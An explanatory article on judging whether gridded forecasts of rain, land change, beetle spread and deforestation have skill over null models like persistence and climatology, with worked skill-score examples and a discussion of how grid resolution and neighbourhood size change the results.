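# Does a spatial forecast beat persistence? Null models and the effect of resolution on skill

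## What does it mean for a forecast on a grid to have skill?

A spatial forecast makes a prediction for every cell of a grid. Researchers make such forecasts for rainfall, the conversion of farmland to city, sea ice and armed conflict. Once the forecast period is over, they can compare the forecast with observations, which meteorologists call verification and land-change modellers call validation. Accuracy is how closely the forecast and observations agree. Skill is the improvement in accuracy over a null model, which is a simple forecast made without the model under test. A common null model is persistence, which repeats the latest observed map unchanged.

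The distinction between accuracy and skill matters because much of the world stays the same from one map to the next, so a forecast can be right almost everywhere simply because almost nothing changed. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the World Meteorological Organization's working group on the subject (JWGFVR), notes that forecasts may be more accurate in one place than in another simply because the weather there is easier to forecast, and that a measure of skill accounts for this.

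### Three maps and four outcomes

Testing a forecast against persistence requires three maps of the same area: the last map observed before the forecast, the forecast itself, and the map observed at the forecast date. *Lessons and challenges in land change modeling* (Pontius, Castella and colleagues, 2018) describes a comparison of 13 modelling applications for which each participant had to submit these three maps. The organisers also asked participants how they would compare the maps. Few replied, and those who did typically recommended the percentage of cells on which the forecast and the later map agree. That measure ignores the first map, so it does not distinguish cells where the model correctly predicted a change from cells where it was right because nothing changed.

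In the simplest case each cell either has an event or does not, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Event in the observation | No event in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Event in the forecast** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No event in the forecast** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The definition of an event differs between fields. Meteorologists usually define it as a quantity above some threshold, such as more than 1 mm of rain in an hour. For land-change modellers the event is change itself, so *Validating models of one-way land change* (Harati, Perez and colleagues, 2021) defines a hit as a correctly simulated change and a correct rejection as correctly simulated persistence. The choice of event affects the null model's entries in the table. If the event is change, persistence never predicts it, so it has no hits or false alarms and all its errors are misses. If the event is rain,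 persistence has a hit wherever it was raining on the last map and is still raining.

Maps with more than two categories allow a fifth outcome, which Pontius and colleagues call a wrong hit. The model correctly predicts that a cell will change but gets the new category wrong, for example by predicting that farmland will become forest when it becomes housing.

### The skill score

Accuracy in a yes/no comparison is the number of hits and correct rejections divided by the number of cells. For amounts, such as millimetres of rain, a standard measure is the mean squared error (MSE). One takes the gap between forecast and observation in each cell, squares it, and averages the squares over the map:

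$$\text{MSE} = \frac{(x_1 - y_1)^2 + (x_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (x_N - y_N)^2}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of cells, $x_i$ the forecast value in cell $i$ and $y_i$ the observed value. A perfect forecast has an MSE of zero. Because of the squaring, large errors weigh heavily. In a sample of ten temperature forecasts that JWGFVR uses as an illustration, the MSE is 10 squared degrees, and one forecast that was 6 degrees too warm supplies more than a third of it. On a yes/no map with events coded as 1 and everything else as 0, each wrong cell adds 1 to the sum and each correct cell adds nothing, so the MSE is just the share of cells that are wrong.

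The skill score sets any such measure against the same measure for the null model:

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{forecast}} - \text{score}_{\text{null}}}{\text{score}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{score}_{\text{null}}}$$

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the null model, and a negative score means the null model did better. A perfect forecast has an MSE of 0, so when MSE is the measure, the formula simplifies to $1 - \text{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}/\text{MSE}_{\text{null}}$.

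Suppose 5 cells change on a map of 100. Persistence is right in the other 95. A model predicts change in 4 cells and is right about 3, so it has 3 hits, 1 false alarm, 2 misses and 94 correct rejections. That makes 97 correct cells and a skill score of (97 − 95)/(100 − 95) = 0.4, which means the model closes 40% of the gap between persistence and a perfect forecast. The MSE version gives the same score, 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4.

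Another model might also predict 4 changes but get only 2 of them right. It then has 2 hits, 2 false alarms, 3 misses and 93 correct rejections, so 95 cells are again correct. The forecast is 95% correct, but its skill score is zero because the 2 false alarms cancel the gain from the 2 hits.

### Accuracy without skill

The best-known real case is from 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into a table of 2,803 forecasts with 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections, so 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases. Finley's forecasts contain 95 errors and Gilbert's rule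 51, so with accuracy as the measure and Gilbert's rule as the null model, Finley's skill score is about −0.86.

The forecasts don't seem worthless, since they caught 28 of 51 tornadoes and Gilbert's rule can never catch one. Gilbert saw this too, and proposed a measure that leaves out correct rejections and subtracts the hits expected from random forecasting. Murphy reports that Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.216 on this measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether the same forecasts have skill thus depends on the null model and the measure, so a claim of skill is incomplete unless it names both.

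Far more elaborate models can still do worse than persistence. Phapale and Sharma (2026), in *Attention U-Net Cellular Automata for Multi-Class Land Use and Land Cover Change*, simulated the land cover of Lucknow, India, in 2020 from the map of 2010. Only 8.08% of the area changed, so persistence was right on 91.92%. Their neural networks reached accuracies between 89.51% and 91.85%, and a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) reached 85.20%. Each figure would look respectable alone, but the skill scores run from about −0.01 down to −0.83. The random forest found the most real change of any model, with hits on 3.77% of the area, but it also produced false alarms on 10.50%.

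Accuracy also misleads in comparisons between places. Among the 13 applications that Pontius and colleagues discuss, Santa Barbara has the highest percentage correct, 97%, and Cho Don the lowest, 54%. They attribute this mainly to the landscapes. Santa Barbara changed very little, and the model predicted less than half that amount of change, while Cho Don changed more than any other landscape in the set.

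### One displaced storm, two errors

So far every wrong cell has counted the same. This is harsh on a forecast that has an event in almost the right place. Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, show the difficulty on a grid of nine cells. One cell receives 4 mm of rain. A detailed forecast has the full 4 mm, but in the wrong cell. A smooth forecast spreads the same total over four cells, one of which is correct. Such maps could look like this, in millimetres:

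```
Observed      Detailed      Smooth
0  0  0       0  0  0       0  0  0
0  4  0       0  0  4       0  1  1
0  0  0       0  0  0       0  1  1
```

A forecast of no rain at all makes a useful third competitor. With 1 mm as the threshold for an event, the results are these:

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | MSE (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.56 |
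| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1.33 |
| No rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.78 |

The detailed forecast has a miss where the rain fell and a false alarm where it did not, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Its squared error is exactly twice that of forecasting no rain. *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* (Haiden and Lledó, 2023), an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, reports the same doubling for the absolute error. If the area was dry on the last observed map, persistence also forecasts no rain, so the detailed forecast has an MSE skill score of −1 against it. The score would be the same if the forecast storm were in a far corner of the grid, because a comparison at grid scale (cell by cell, with no tolerance for displacement) ignores how far the forecast rain is from the observed rain.

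The smooth forecast has a skill score of 0.25, but it loses its one hit if the threshold is raised to 4 mm. It contains no heavy rain, which might matter much more to someone waiting for a flood warning than an error of one cell. Averaging the rain over all nine cells before comparing changes the ranking of the forecasts, because the detailed and smooth forecasts then both match the observation perfectly, while "no rain" does not.

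A sharp forecast that partly overlaps the observed rain can still score worse than a flat one. Goeber and Wilson also consider a rain area beside a dry area of equal width, and compare a sharp but shifted forecast with a flat one of half the intensity over both. If the intensity is 1 and a fraction $f$ of the forecast rain is in the right place, the MSE is $1 - f$ for the sharp forecast and ¼ for the flat one. The sharp forecast therefore has the lower MSE only if more than three quarters of its rain area is correctly placed. More generally, they show that for a given correlation $R$ between forecast and observation, the MSE is lowest when the forecast varies only $R$ times as much as the observations. Flattening maps that correlate at 0.6 with the observations could therefore improve their score.

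This is why a finer model can appear worse. *Performance Evaluation of the WeatherEx Forecasting System (WFS) for Extreme Monsoon Rainfall* (2026) compares a 4-km and a 6-km rainfall product against the same 108 stations in Kerala, India. The finer product detected substantially more of the falls above 200 mm, but its average errors were much larger, which the study attributes to displacement.

### What "resolution" can mean

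A sentence such as "the forecast is better at 10 km" can refer to at least three different widths.

A model's grid spacing is the distance between the points at which it calculates. The smallest feature the model can represent is larger than this. *Wrong but verifiable*, a blog post from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, puts it at five to seven times the grid spacing, or 15 to 21 km for a 3-km model.

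Another is the cell size of the grid on which the analyst compares the maps, which can differ from the model's. The analyst can coarsen the grid by merging cells into larger, non-overlapping blocks, a step called aggregation. For Worcester, Massachusetts, Pontius and colleagues have data with 30-m cells but know of no one who needs a prediction accurate to 30 m. Some people there would like to know what recent trends imply to within a few kilometres. They suggest that it may be best to run a model on a fine grid and judge its output on coarser ones.

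Another scale is the width of a neighbourhood, a window that moves across the map from cell to cell while the cells keep their size. The usual procedure starts with a window of one cell and widens it to 3 × 3 and beyond (Ebert 2009, *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*). *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses a window 11 cells (about 33 km) wide and marks its central cell as stormy if there is a storm anywhere inside, in both the forecast and the observations. This enlarges each storm, so a forecast storm 10 km from the real one overlaps most of it.

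A result for one of these widths may not hold for another. A model that beats persistence on 5-km blocks might not beat it when run at 5-km spacing, because changing the model's spacing changes the forecast, while coarsening the comparison grid does not. Results can also differ between blocks and moving windows. Blocks have fixed edges, so a storm forecast one cell out of place can land in the next block and still count as two errors. Moving windows overlap, so a small displacement has little effect on the score wherever it occurs.

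There is some direct evidence of how much this matters. Mittermaier (2019), in *How interpolation and resolution can affect verification scores*, scored the same 4-km rainfall forecasts for the United Kingdom on a 1-km and on a 5-km comparison grid. With a 5-km neighbourhood the scores were 10–15% higher on the 1-km grid, and with a 25-km neighbourhood the two were within 3% of each other. (The finer radar data also came from a revised algorithm, so cell size may not explain the whole gap.)

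*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) varied the neighbourhood instead. It tested HRRRCast, a machine-learned model with 3-km spacing, against HRRR, the conventional US weather model whose analyses it was trained on. For the most intense storms, single HRRRCast forecasts were slightly behind HRRR in cell-by-cell matching, about level when pooled over 6 km, and ahead at 30 km or more. HRRR is much harder to beat than persistence, but the size of the neighbourhood matters in both comparisons. Comparing models is harder still when their grid spacings differ. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared HRRR with GraphCast, a machine-learned global model whose cells are a quarter of a degree wide, and found that the ranking depended on the size of the neighbourhood. Using the same number of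 cells for both models does not make the test equal, because a window of 3 × 3 cells is 9 km across for HRRR and roughly 80 km north to south for GraphCast.

Two research traditions address these problems. Land-change modellers concentrate on change and repeat the comparison at several resolutions, with persistence as the null model. Examples include *Useful techniques of validation for spatially explicit land-change models* and *Comparing the Input, Output, and Validation Maps for Several Models* (Pontius, Boersma and colleagues, 2008), which covers 13 applications. Weather researchers more often keep the original cells and widen the neighbourhood around them, most commonly with the fractions skill score, which compares the fraction of each neighbourhood where the event was forecast with the fraction where it was observed.

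## Which null model should a spatial forecast have to beat?

Finley's tornado forecasts lost to one null model and beat another, and a forecast on a grid has several more possible opponents. The main candidates are these:

| Null model | What it forecasts | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The latest map, unchanged | Its map is closer to the outcome than the latest map is |
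| Damped persistence | The latest map, with every cell pulled part of the way towards its average | It contains information beyond the latest map and the average |
| Advected persistence | The latest pattern, moved along its recent motion | It predicts growth, decay or a change of course |
| Climatology | The long-term average or frequency for the place and season | It predicts something about this occasion, beyond what is usual |
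| Random placement | The right amount of change, in random cells | It places change better than chance |
| Neutral landscape model | Random change under the same constraints as the model | Its own rules add something to its inputs |
| Spread from existing sites | Change in the cells nearest to earlier change | It predicts more than growth at the edges |

Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, set three conditions for a reference method. It should work with whatever type of data is available and require no special knowledge to apply, and researchers should use the most accurate method that qualifies. The last condition is in tension with the other two, because adding a little complexity to a simple rule can nearly always make it a little more accurate.

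### The latest map, the average, and a mixture of the two

For amounts such as temperature, we can calculate which of these null models is hardest to beat. Suppose that a single cell's mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean) stay the same over time (stationarity). Let $x$ be the value on the latest map, $y$ the value at the forecast date, and $r$ the correlation between them. A departure from the mean carries over in full when $r$ is 1, and the two values have no linear relation when $r$ is 0.

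Climatology forecasts $\mu$, so its expected squared error is just the variance:

$$E[(y-\mu)^2] = s^2$$

Persistence forecasts $x$. Its error is the difference between two departures from the mean, $(y-\mu)-(x-\mu)$, and the average product of those departures is $rs^2$, so

$$E[(y-x)^2] = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$$

When the correlation $r$ is zero, persistence has twice the error of climatology, because the latest map's departure from the average adds as much error as the departure it fails to predict. Persistence is more accurate than climatology only if $2(1-r)$ is below 1, so $r$ must exceed 0.5.

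Damped persistence keeps a share $a$ of the latest departure and forecasts $\mu + a(x-\mu)$. Setting $a$ to 1 gives persistence and setting it to 0 gives climatology. The expected squared error is $s^2(1 - 2ar + a^2)$, which is smallest when $a = r$. The error is then

$$s^2(1-r^2)$$

This is never larger than either of the other two errors. It equals the error of climatology only when $r$ is 0, and the error of persistence only when $r$ is 1. Here are some values, in units of $s^2$:

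| Correlation $r$ | Persistence | Climatology | Damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the time Murphy (1992) compared the three errors in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when persistence beats climatology, and for about as long that a mixture of the two beats both. He was surprised that forecasters had hardly changed their practice. He also expected skill scores for many operational weather forecasts to fall if the mixture became the reference.

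Seasonal forecasters use damped persistence as a forecast in its own right. Barnston et al. (2010) describe a system that forecasts sea-surface temperatures outside the tropics by damping the previous month's departures from average with an e-folding time of three months. This leaves 37% of a departure after three months and 14% after six. If this rate of damping is optimal, $r$ falls to 0.5 after about two months, and from then on the seasonal average is a better forecast than the unchanged map.

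### Winning by smoothing alone

From these formulas, damped persistence has a skill score of $(1-r)/2$ against the unchanged map, although it contains no information beyond that map and the average. The score is 0.10 at $r = 0.8$ and 0.35 at $r = 0.3$. A score of 0.35 could be mistaken for real forecasting skill, but at $r = 0.3$ it takes only multiplying every departure from the average on the latest map by 0.3. A complex model that has only learned to produce smooth maps can get the same score.

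A common safeguard is to require a forecast to beat both persistence and climatology. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), which tests a weather model that combines physics with machine learning, defines useful skill this way. It uses root-mean-square error (the square root of the MSE). At long lead times, persistence levels off at $\sqrt{2}$ times the error of climatology on this measure, which matches the bottom row of the table. Requiring both is better than requiring persistence alone, but a model can pass and still lose to damped persistence. At $r = 0.5$, persistence and climatology both have an MSE of 1.00 and damped persistence has 0.75, so a model with an MSE of 0.85 beats the first two but not the third.

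A forecaster can also apply the same kind of damping to the model. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, use the fact that any forecast, once rescaled to minimise its squared error, has an error of $s^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is its correlation with the observations. Damped persistence is simply the latest map after this rescaling. A rescaled model therefore beats damped persistence exactly when the model's forecasts correlate more strongly with the outcome than the latest observations do (assuming both correlations are positive). The corresponding skill score is

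$$1 - \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-r^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.85$ and $r = 0.8$, this is about 0.23. Mayer and Yang call it a potential score because a forecast with a large bias can still correlate well with the observations but would need correction before use.

Mayer and Yang's comparison of 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts shows how much the rescaling can matter. Measured by root-mean-square error, the skill score against damped persistence was 36.1% for the set with the lowest squared error and 33.7% for the set with the lowest absolute error. Their potential scores were 36.4% and 36.1%, so most of the apparent difference in skill came from how the forecasts were scaled. Mayer and Yang conclude that researchers who score forecasts by absolute error should also tune the null model to absolute error.

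A damped persistence map varies only $r$ times as much as the real one, so at $r = 0.3$ it is nearly flat. It would forecast a value two standard deviations above the mean only if the latest value were already almost seven standard deviations above it. Damped persistence is therefore hard to beat on squared error but very easy to beat on rare extremes, where ordinary persistence may be the harder test.

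### Whose average?

A researcher can make climatology a weaker null model by averaging over places with different climates. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in one region and 10% in another. A null model that forecasts the pooled frequency, 50%, everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.25. Forecasting each region's own frequency gives 0.09, a skill score of 0.64 against the pooled forecast, without using any information about the day's weather. Hamill and Juras (2006) list three widely used scores that can misestimate skill, including the standard one for probability forecasts. Defining climatology as the average *for the place and season* guards against this.

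Correlating forecasts directly with observations can give misleadingly high values because both follow the seasons, according to the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015). Forecasters therefore subtract the climate average from both and correlate the departures. The $r$ in the formulas above has to be this correlation. Otherwise, persistence might appear to have a correlation of 0.9 just because mountains are usually colder than valleys.

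For yes/no events, climatology is a probability, so a researcher who needs a yes-or-no forecast has to round it. If the event occurs less than half the time, the rounded forecast is always "no". Gilbert's "no tornado" rule was climatology rounded in this way.

### Recent motion and recent trends

A storm 10 km wide that moves at 40 km/h completely leaves the area it covered in 15 minutes. After that, persistence incurs the double penalty, and a model can beat it just by moving the storm. Advected persistence removes this advantage. The forecaster estimates the rain's speed and direction from the last few radar maps, then shifts the latest pattern to match without changing its intensity. The error formula for persistence still applies if $r$ is the correlation between the shifted and observed patterns. The usefulness of advected persistence depends on how long rain areas keep their shape,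 which varies greatly with their size. A model that beats it must have predicted something about how storms grow, weaken or turn.

A null model can extrapolate a trend over time, just as it can extrapolate motion across a map. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a null model for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They used regression to combine persistence, the latest month-to-month trend and climatology, and deliberately left out any physics so that the result would be the best possible "no-skill" forecast. Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There*, applied it to the very strong El Niño of 1997–98, the first major one that many groups had tried to predict in real time. At lead times of up to eight months, the groups' forecasts were no better than this baseline. This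 was a single, unusual event, but the forecasts would have looked much better against plain persistence because temperatures rose so steeply.

### Change placed at random

Damping has no direct equivalent for land cover, because one cannot average "forest" and "housing". Persistence also never predicts change, so land-change modellers have looked for null models that do.

The simplest null model is random placement, which changes the right number of cells but chooses them at random. If a share $p$ of the cells changes, the expected share of hits is $p^2$, and the expected shares of misses and false alarms are $p(1-p)$ each. On a map of 100 cells with 5 changes, random placement averages 0.25 hits and 9.5 errors, while persistence has 5 errors. At grid scale, random placement is less accurate than persistence whenever less than half the map changes, so it is a poor test there. It does better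 on coarse cells, where the amount of change matters more than its position. Harati and colleagues also object that the comparison is irrelevant for a process such as an insect outbreak, since everyone already knows that outbreaks do not spread at random.

Many land-change models receive the future total of each category as an input, along with restrictions on where change can happen, so a model may look good because of its inputs. *Neutral models of landscape change as benchmarks* (Hagen-Zanker and Lajoie, 2008) addresses this problem with neutral models that meet the same constraints as the model under test and change as little of the map as possible, but are otherwise random. Any difference in performance between the two must then come from the tested model's own rules.

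*Modified Neutral Models as Benchmarks to Evaluate the Dynamics of Land System* (2017) describes the two versions. The random constraint match model picks a category that has to shrink, picks one of its cells at random, and converts it to a category that has to grow. It repeats this until the totals are right. The growing cluster model does the same but converts only cells on the edge between a shrinking category and a growing one, so that existing patches expand. *Neutral models as a way to evaluate the Sea Level Affecting Marshes* (Wu, Yeager and colleagues, 2015) used both versions to test a common model of wetland change.

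The 2017 study also lets the user set a null model between these two by choosing a number $p$ from 0 to 1. If 10 of the 50 cells in a category must change, the null model draws them from the $(50-10)p + 10$ cells closest to the growing category. At $p = 0$ there are 10 candidates, so the nearest 10 cells all change. At $p = 0.3$ there are 22 candidates, and at $p = 1$ there are 50, so change can fall anywhere in the category. The study's own model of land use in Jilin province, China, outperformed the null maps across the whole range of $p$ on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

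Hagen-Zanker and Lajoie got a more mixed result for the island of La Réunion. Their land-use model reproduced the structure of the landscape better than the neutral models at every scale, but it predicted the location of each land use better only at coarse scales. If they had compared the model with a null model that was easier to beat, or at a single scale, they could have reported a clear success or a clear failure.

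### Spread from existing sites

New houses tend to appear beside old ones, and loggers usually clear forest from the edge inwards. A null model that predicts change next to earlier change uses only this regularity.

Harati and colleagues built a null model for the spread of the mountain pine beetle, which kills pines in western North America. They already had two simulations of its spread through British Columbia from 2008 to 2014. One came from logistic regression, a statistical method for yes/no outcomes, and the other from a random forest. Both used elevation, slope and other terrain features, along with several measures of how much infestation surrounded each 400-m cell. The null model used only the number of grid steps from each cell to the nearest cell that had beetles in 2008.

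All three methods rank the cells from most to least likely to change. Such rankings are often summarised by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cell that changed ranks above a randomly chosen cell that did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression reached 0.79, the random forest 0.83 and the distance baseline 0.86. The baseline's curve lay above the random forest's at every cut-off. The baseline also beat logistic regression on total area, though logistic regression was fairly good at identifying the cells at greatest risk.

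To turn the rankings into maps, the researchers chose cut-offs that made the predicted amount of change as close as possible to the observed amount, about 6% of the area. For the baseline, this meant predicting change in every cell within two steps of an old infestation. Because the researchers used the observed amount to make all three maps, the comparison tests only the predicted locations of change.

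Comparing error counts can show that a simulation has more hits than the baseline, but not whether the two correctly predict the same changes. Harati and colleagues therefore compared four maps at once: the observed maps of 2008 and 2014, the simulation and the baseline. The baseline divides the forest into a near zone, where it predicts change everywhere, and a far zone, where it predicts none. A simulation's hits in the far zone are changes that the baseline missed, and its misses in the near zone are changes that the baseline predicted correctly. Both simulations predicted too little change in the near zone and too much in the far zone, and the random forest simulation was worse.

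The study covers one outbreak, and its baseline is a poor forecast. Half of the new infestations were three or more steps from an old one, and some were hundreds of kilometres away, so the baseline map missed at least half of them. Wind can carry beetles much further than a distance rule allows, and roads can have a similar effect on the growth of cities. Harati and colleagues suggest building such effects into the baseline when they are already known. Even so, neither simulation ranked the cells as well as distance alone, even though both had information about nearby infestations.

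Past deforestation also seems hard to improve on as a predictor of future deforestation. Purves and Stanton (2025), in *Forecasting the future of forests with AI*, describe a deep-learning model from Google that predicts which pixels will lose their forest next. A version given only the location and year of past deforestation was as accurate as versions given the full satellite images. This suggests that anyone who compared a model that used the images only with random placement would have attributed to the images skill that was already available from the deforestation record. It does not show that a simple distance rule would have done as well, because a neural network is much more flexible.

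Most land-change modellers have not tested their models this way. Harati and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by van Vliet and colleagues, *A review of current calibration and validation practices in land-change modeling*, which found that only 30% of 114 modelling works used any baseline or benchmark.

### The strongest null model or the same one for everyone?

Murphy wrote that researchers generally agree on using the most accurate naive method as the reference. The main argument for this is that a forecast compared with a weak null model gets credit for skill that a better naive method would also have. Suppose a model has an error of $0.30s^2$ in two places, one where $r$ is 0.8 and one where it is 0.3. Its skill score against climatology is 0.70 in both places. Against damped persistence, it is 0.17 where $r$ is 0.8 and 0.67 where $r$ is 0.3. The climatology scores are easy to compare, but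 they don't show that where $r$ is 0.8, damped persistence could have achieved most of the 0.70 using only the latest map.

It is hard to settle on "the most accurate simple method" because someone can always propose another. Voyant and colleagues add a null model that uses two past observations and an estimate of measurement noise, and it beats damped persistence in many of their tests. They advise forecasters to try every available reference method for their own site and lead time. If everyone does this, two papers may use different null models, and a difference in their skill scores could come from the forecasts or from the null models. Forecasters may also be tempted to try fewer methods, since a weaker null model gives their forecast a higher skill score.

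This problem has been acute in solar forecasting. Dazhi Yang complained that "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible" (Meteorological Technology International, *Researcher develops standard for assessing accuracy of solar weather forecasts*). His study, *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), compared null models at 32 sites worldwide and recommended the optimal mixture of climatology and persistence as the standard. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* then recommended it for the whole field.

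Carbon markets need a fixed rule even more, because money depends on the result. Verra, which sets standards for carbon credits, uses maps of deforestation risk to decide how much forest a project area would have lost without protection. In *Criteria to Confirm Models that Simulate Deforestation and Carbon Disturbance*, Pontius (2018) examined one possible rule, that a model's figure of merit (correctly predicted change divided by all change that was observed, predicted or both) should at least equal the percentage of forest lost in the calibration period. If 5% is lost in each period, placing the right amount of loss at random would score about 2.6%. The 5% pass mark is only about double that score, and a distance rule might meet it easily.

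Verra's *Unplanned Deforestation Allocation (UDEF-A)* (2024) prescribes a benchmark model. The analyst sorts the forest into classes by distance from its edge, measures each class's rate of forest loss in each administrative division during the first half of a historical period, and applies those rates to the second half. The analyst then adjusts the predicted total to match the amount of forest actually lost, so that the test measures only how well the model places the loss. Any alternative model must have a smaller median error than the benchmark in both halves, on a grid whose cells are about the size of a typical project (roughly 95,000 hectares in Verra's example).

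Both fields have fixed the method for building the null model and use local data to estimate its values. This seems the best available compromise, because the null model adapts to places where the latest map or the forest edge is unusually informative, but researchers cannot choose one that is easy to beat. It works only if they estimate the values from data that precede the forecast, as Verra's benchmark does for its rates of loss but not for the total.

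Researchers in a field without such a standard can still report two scores, one against persistence and one against the strongest simple rule they can find. The score against the strongest rule is better evidence of skill, but the score against persistence is easier to compare. Persistence needs only one map and has no settings to adjust, so two groups with the same data will always compute the same null score.

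## Why is a map of no change so hard to beat?

Persistence is wrong only where the land changed, so its accuracy is 100% minus the percentage of the map that changed. When little changes, a model can improve on it only slightly. In *Intensity Analysis and the Figure of Merit’s Components*, Varga, Pontius and colleagues simulated the 2012 land cover of a 25 × 25 km area of northeast Hungary from the 2006 map. Their simulation was 97.4% correct. But only 1.12% of the area changed, so persistence was 98.9% correct, and the simulation's skill score relative to persistence is about −1.3.

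The simulation predicted too much change and put most of it in the wrong places. It extrapolated from 2000–2006, when about 5,700 of the map's million cells became built-up land or other artificial surfaces, and predicted another 5,600 by 2012. Only about 700 cells actually made that change. The simulation also put new growth around the edges of existing patches, while most real change came in compact, isolated ones. Varga and colleagues wanted to demonstrate validation methods, so they kept the software's default settings and gave it no maps of which land was suitable for each use. A more careful model might have placed more of the change correctly, but even a perfect one would have beaten persistence by only 1.12 percentage points.

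### Hits against false alarms

Comparing the first map, the forecast and the later map gives each cell one of five outcomes. Persistence can be marked right or wrong in the same cells:

| Outcome | What happened | Model | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit ($H$) | Change, as predicted | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong hit ($W$) | Change, but to a different category from the one predicted | Wrong | Wrong |
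| Miss ($M$) | Change where the model predicted none | Wrong | Wrong |
| False alarm ($F$) | No change where the model predicted some | Wrong | Right |
| Correct rejection | No change, as predicted | Right | Right |

The last two columns differ only for hits and false alarms. Persistence makes $H + W + M$ errors and the model makes $W + M + F$, so the model's advantage is

$$(H + W + M) - (W + M + F) = H - F$$

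At grid scale, a model beats persistence exactly when it has more hits than false alarms. Dividing hits minus false alarms by the number of cells that changed gives the skill score, $(H-F)/(H+W+M)$. For the random forest that Phapale and Sharma tested in Lucknow, hits minus false alarms are −6.73% of the area, which matches the gap between the model's accuracy and persistence's, apart from rounding.

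Suppose a map has 1,000 cells, 300 of them city and 700 farmland. Over ten years, 50 farmland cells become city. A model also predicts 50 new city cells, of which 20 are correct, so it has 20 hits, 30 misses, 30 false alarms and 920 correct rejections. The model is 94% correct, while persistence is 95% correct. The model's skill score is (20 − 30)/50 = −0.2.

The model finds more than five times as many changes as chance would, since choosing 50 farmland cells at random would give 3.6 hits on average. It still does worse than persistence, because beating persistence takes 26 hits out of 50. With only one kind of transition there are no wrong hits, so more than half of the predicted changes must be right, however rare change is. Here 1 farmland cell in 14 changes, so the model has to pick out cells that are more than seven times as likely to change as the average farmland cell. In the Hungarian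 area they would have to be about 45 times as likely.

Some landscapes may have no cell whose chance of change is above one half. In such a landscape, the yes/no map with the highest expected accuracy is the map of no change, even if a model estimates every cell's chance perfectly. A model that loses to persistence may therefore still have learned something about where change is likely.

The threshold of one half comes from counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A conservation agency might consider overlooking a clearing four times as bad as sending an inspector to intact forest. With those weights, the model in the example has a weighted error of 4 × 30 + 30 = 150 and persistence has 4 × 50 = 200, so the model does better. Few land-change studies state such weights, and percentage correct counts both errors equally by default.

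### The figure of merit

The figure of merit leaves out correct rejections, so a large unchanged area can't raise the score. In terms of the other four outcomes, it is

$$\text{figure of merit} = \frac{H}{H + W + M + F}$$

The figure of merit is 20/80 = 25% in the example. Persistence always scores 0% because it has no hits, so a model needs only one hit to beat it on this measure. The figure of merit can still show whether a model beats persistence on accuracy.

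If there is only one kind of transition and the model predicts the right amount of it, $W$ is zero and $M$ equals $F$, so the figure of merit is $H/(H+2F)$. The model ties with persistence when $H$ equals $F$, which gives a figure of merit of one third, and beats persistence exactly when the figure of merit is higher.

The rule fails if the model predicts the wrong amount of change. Suppose the model in the example ranks its 50 cells by confidence, and 8 of the top 10 are hits. If it predicts change only in those 10, it has 8 hits, 2 false alarms and 42 misses. Its accuracy rises to 95.6%, which beats persistence, but its figure of merit falls to 8/52, or 15%. A model that predicted 110 changes and found all 50 real ones would have a figure of merit of 45% but still lose to persistence, because its 60 false alarms outnumber its 50 hits. The figure of merit guarantees a win whatever the amount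 only when it is above 50%, because hits then outnumber misses and false alarms combined.

This is why Varga and colleagues recommend reporting the four components as well. In Hungary the figure of merit was about 0.7%, which could mean that the model predicted hardly any change or that it put the change in the wrong places. The components show that the locations were wrong. The model predicted change on 1.53% of the area, more than really occurred, but had hits on only 0.02%.

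### Thirteen applications of nine models

Robert Gilmore Pontius, a geographer at Clark University, began the best-known test of land-change models against persistence by inviting modellers to contribute any case study they liked. Seven laboratories sent 13 applications from nine countries. The nine models included statistical regressions, cellular automata (which update each cell by rules about its neighbours), machine learning and one agent-based model (which simulates individual land users). Pontius and colleagues published the comparison in 2008, and a group with mostly the same members revisited it in 2018.

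Pontius and colleagues report in the later work that 7 of the 13 applications were more accurate than persistence at the resolution of the original data. In 12 of the 13, errors outnumbered correctly predicted changes, so the figure of merit was below 50%. Reaching 50% is a stricter test than beating persistence, and at least six of the seven applications that beat persistence fell short of it.

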